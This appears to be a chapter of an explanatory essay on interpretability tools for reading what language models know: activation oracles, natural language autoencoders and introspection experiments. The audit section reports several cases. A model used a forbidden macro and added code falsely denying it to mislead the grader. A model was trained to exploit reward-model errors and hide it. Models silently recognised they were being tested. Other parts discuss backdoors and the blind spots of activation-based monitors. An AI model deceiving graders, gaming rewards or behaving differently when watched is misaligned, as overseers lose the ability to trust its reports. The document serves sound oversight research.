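The researchers passed readings of the models' activations to a smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the models' secrets. One reading came from the *logit lens*, which feeds an activation from a middle layer straight into the model's last step, where activations become probabilities for the next word. Another came from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both could show strong signals for "female" while the user-gender model denied knowing the user's gender. The readings improved the auditor's guesses in all three settings, though less than the best methods that used only the models' text.

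*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports best success rates for these internal readings of 4 percent on the Taboo words and 52 percent on the encoded instructions. The auditor had one guess at the word and five at the instruction. A different reader extracted considerably more from the activations, so the 4 percent doesn't mean that they lacked the word.

### Activation oracles

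That reader was an *activation oracle*, a copy of a language model that Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains some placeholders and a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. The researchers take an activation $v$ from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

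The oracle then writes an answer in the usual way. It learned to do this from about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone the model had been told to take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the ones that produced the activation. Anyone can make examples of this last kind from any text without labelling it.

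The oracle's training included no activations from models with secrets, but it still named 21 percent of the Taboo words, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method, and 59 percent of the encoded instructions, compared with 52 percent. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported its results. These are good results for asking a general tool a single question, although the oracle still missed about four in five secret words.

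Training an oracle on the model it has to read can make it worse at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports results for Taboo models that were trained only on the game and that would give hints. An ordinary oracle named the secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35 percent for one trained on a model with the same secret.

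### Into words and back

Someone has to know the right answers to most of an oracle's training questions. The same limit applied to Christiano and colleagues' reporter, since people can only label what they can check. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs no such answers, the *natural language autoencoder*, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two models together, both starting as copies of the target model.

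The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one word, in a layer past the middle. They insert $h$ into the prompt of the *verbalizer* in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target cut off at the same layer, sees only this description and produces an activation of its own, $\hat h$. Training lowers the average squared distance between the two,

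$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to closer reconstructions more likely.

A fresh copy of a language model has never had one of its own late activations in place of a word, and at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin by training both models on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text that produced each activation. They measure progress by the share of variation explained,

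$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always answering with the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The summaries alone bring the pair to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the joint training brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes, the descriptions also become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

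### What a good reconstruction guarantees

If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain enough information for the reconstructor to tell this activation from others, but it need not be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training objective doesn't even require the description to be legible.

The five-cell tracker shows that a verbalizer can have zero reconstruction error even when its sentences are false. Suppose it has five sentences, "The diamond is in cell 1" to "The diamond is in cell 5", and uses a different one for each of the states $s_1$ to $s_5$. There are $5! = 120$ ways to pair sentences with states. A reconstructor can learn any of these pairings and recover the state exactly, so all 120 have zero error. Only one pairing makes every sentence true, and 44 make every sentence false.

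The real descriptions stay close to their ordinary meaning because of where the two models start. Both already use English as people do, and both learn from the summaries what kind of description to write. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far. In some early runs without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by altering the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to rely on odd choices of wording. But this test would not expose a consistent mistranslation. If the verbalizer always called $s_1$ "cell 2", a reconstructor that could process French would still recover $s_1$ from the French for "cell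 2".

Editing the description's content is a better test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse". They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time.

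The edit may have only made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain this way. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference at one point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't specify what number to give. The same test would catch the mislabelled tracker, because editing a description to read "cell 3" would make the network draw the diamond somewhere else.

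A description can also be true and leave out what matters. With a score between 0.6 and 0.8, a fifth or more of the variation is missing from the reconstruction, and a rare fact contributes very little to the total. Suppose tampering occurs in a share $p$ of scenes and shifts the activation by a distance $d$, independently of everything else, and let $V$ be the total variation. A pair of models that captured everything except tampering would lose

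$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{V}$$

from its score. If one scene in 1,000 involves tampering and the shift is large, with $d^2 = V$, the loss is about 0.1 percent. Training would have little reason to make the verbalizer mention it.

Errors are also common. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's themes were more often right than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions at neighbouring words. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the descriptions did not become more truthful as reconstruction improved. All these checks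 concern claims about what the text contains, which can be verified by reading it, but there is no comparable way to verify claims about the model's own thinking.

### What the audits found

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found questions that had been translated into English with answers still in the original language.

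In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. They referred to deception only at the misreported answer, not before it, so the researchers read these references as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. A separate method for tracing which features affect an output supported the explanation that the model had used its earlier answer.

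During a training run, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. The model gave no reason in its written output. The descriptions characterized the line as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the work.

In the largest study, researchers examined whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They took 50 random words from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those words referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its writing. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the descriptions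 showed less awareness than the model's own text. They didn't mention the model's suspicion even next to the words in which it voiced it.

An automated investigator also used the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Developers had trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those errors and hide that it was doing so. The investigator could identify this motive from the descriptions without access to the training data. However, a verbalizer for a later layer described particular errors without linking them to a reward model.

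These findings are most convincing where the descriptions suggested a cause and the researchers confirmed it by other means. Anthropic has since begun running monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But his team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

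### Contents that never reach words

A network may be unable to put some of what it uses into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may respond to the trigger without being able to name it, even when other methods can detect it.

*Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, makes a more general claim. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind in which most processing is local and specialised, and only a few contents at a time enter a shared workspace, where they become available to memory, planning and speech together. If language models have such a workspace and can verbalize only what it contains, a state outside it could still affect the output by some narrower route without appearing in any verbal report.

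Tacit knowledge, in the sense Evans distinguished from belief, would often be missing from the workspace. If the SmartVault's predictor had only tacit knowledge of tampering, a reporter with access only to the workspace couldn't report it, and the owner couldn't take the lack of a report as evidence that the predictor had missed the tampering.

The July paper also introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average to translate an activation into words. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards them. In preliminary tests, this version more reliably found the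 intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But its readings are still words, so a state that corresponds to no word, as in an ontology mismatch, would be easy to miss.

### Asking the model about itself

The simplest reporter would be the model itself. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes this approach from training separate models to interpret a target from outside. But a model may invent a plausible account of its own thinking, and conversation alone can't show whether it has.

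Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' self-reports by planting the state to be reported. He identified the activity pattern that represented a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and measured how this affected the model's reports about itself. According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026), Claude Opus noticed an injected word about one time in five and never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey found that some models could also distinguish their own earlier output from words he had inserted into their responses, but he calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

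A model may detect more than it reports. Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied that anything had been injected, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its inner layers, and these signs faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the detection rate in its answers rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, so the model was far from reliable, but it was responding partly to the specific concept and not just to a general disturbance.

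Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a test of introspection. A model must not be able to pass by using cues in the input, and passing must require it to represent its own representations, not just what they are about. They re-examined an experiment in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. They also found that, in experiments like Lindsey's, models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to the input. This suggests that the models were noticing that something was odd rather than that their activations had been changed.

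Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a related standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use that takes no more computation. They tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. A model might guess that its temperature is high because its last paragraph reads strangely, but an outsider could make the same guess from the same paragraph, so this would not count as introspection.

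*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of injection experiments and repeats many of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He still considers the question open, because the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test this way.

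These standards are not equally important for eliciting latent knowledge. The SmartVault's owner needs a reporter whose answer depends on the state that represents the diamond, not on other cues that would suggest the same answer. The reporter doesn't need to represent its own representations, because a direct translator only has to convert that state into a sentence about the diamond.

### Reading and inferring

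A capable reporter, like a powerful enough probe, can work out an answer that the network doesn't represent. The human simulator is the extreme case, but a reporter could also make better inferences than a person would.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that their verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it receives one activation rather than the whole text, but they accept that it could describe things the activation doesn't contain. They also give more weight to what a verbalizer writes unprompted than to an oracle's answer, because a question can hint at the expected answer. When one of their oracles was asked why a model had replied as it did to a request about electronic locks, the oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

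The study of test awareness shows how hard it is to tell whether a verbalizer is reporting a model's belief or inferring it from the format of the prompt. Nobody can observe whether Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should have affected the belief. When they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell. But a verbalizer that only detected the format of an exam question, and reported awareness on that basis, would have produced the same result. The researchers also added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, and measured awareness rose. This is better evidence, because it shows that the verbalizer responds to that representation, though it might still report awareness when the representation is absent.

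The audit of the planted motive has a similar weakness. The verbalizer's training text contained none of the invented documents about reward models, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had been trained on them, so its weights already held their content. It may have decoded the motive from the activations, or the activations may have triggered information already stored in its weights.

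Secret-keeping models remove part of the problem, because the secret is not in the prompt. The hints can still reveal a Taboo word, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore also had their models produce uninformative text. An ordinary oracle still often recovered the word from models trained to give hints, but it did worse on models trained to refuse. Probes identified the secret almost perfectly even while a model was answering an unrelated request, but Bersia and Gaintseva warn that this may only be a lasting trace of the extra training. A fact that a network learned because it was useful for its task might leave no such trace.

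It is also unclear how far a trained reader can go beyond its training data. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compared oracles with a method that involves no training. The researchers stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the words around it. A language model looks up the stored activations most similar to a new one, guesses a common theme, subtracts the direction for that theme and searches again. The method did better than an oracle at finding the concepts in an activation and at eliciting secrets, but it failed on summaries of bills before Congress until the researchers added some legal documents to the store.

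A reader of that kind reports what has usually accompanied similar activations, which is useful when people have written about the same thing before. A plan to rob the vault in a way nobody has described might have no close match except ordinary footage of a diamond on its pedestal. Researchers also know what a planted secret is and what question to ask about it, but they would have neither advantage with such a plan.

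### Two trackers and one replay

A better test would use knowledge that nobody planted but that researchers could establish without the reporter. The two trackers from the five-cell replay could provide such a test. Their forecasts were identical, but erasing the replay signal would show that only one had kept updating its state during the last two actions, while the other still represented the diamond as being in cell 4.

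Suppose the trackers' activations also record the actions, as a larger network's probably would. A reporter given these activations has to output where the tracker represents the diamond to be for each of the nine possible pairs of actions.

| How the reporter answers | Tracker that kept updating | Tracker that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the tracker's state | The real cell | Cell 4 every time |
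| Works it out from the actions | The real cell | The real cell |
| Goes by the footage | Cell 3 every time | Cell 3 every time |

Scoring the reports by whether they are true of the diamond would favor the wrong reporter. The reporter that works out the location from the actions would get all 18 cases right. The one that reads the state would get only 12, because the second tracker's state is wrong in six cases and an accurate report of it repeats the error. The scoring should instead test whether reports match the trackers' states on those six pairs of actions, where the states differ. A reporter that gives the same answer for both trackers can match only one of them, so it can't score above 50 percent, while one that reads the states would score 100 percent.

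The same design would work in the simulated vault and in language models. Researchers would train many networks on the same data and use interventions to find pairs that give the same outputs but differ in what they represent. They would train the reporter on some kinds of fact and test it on others, so that it couldn't succeed by recalling its training. Some of the networks should represent nothing about the fact in question, and a good reporter would have to report its absence. Others should use the fact for only one purpose, so that researchers can test whether reports fail for contents outside any workspace.

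If a reporter passed the test on kinds of fact it had never trained on, and kept passing as the networks grew, that would be strong evidence that it reads what the networks represent. If it gave the same answer for both members of each pair, its successes on planted secrets would give little reason to trust it on the SmartVault. Finding the pairs is the hard part, because in a large network, developing an intervention that reveals what one state represents may take as much work as building the reporter.
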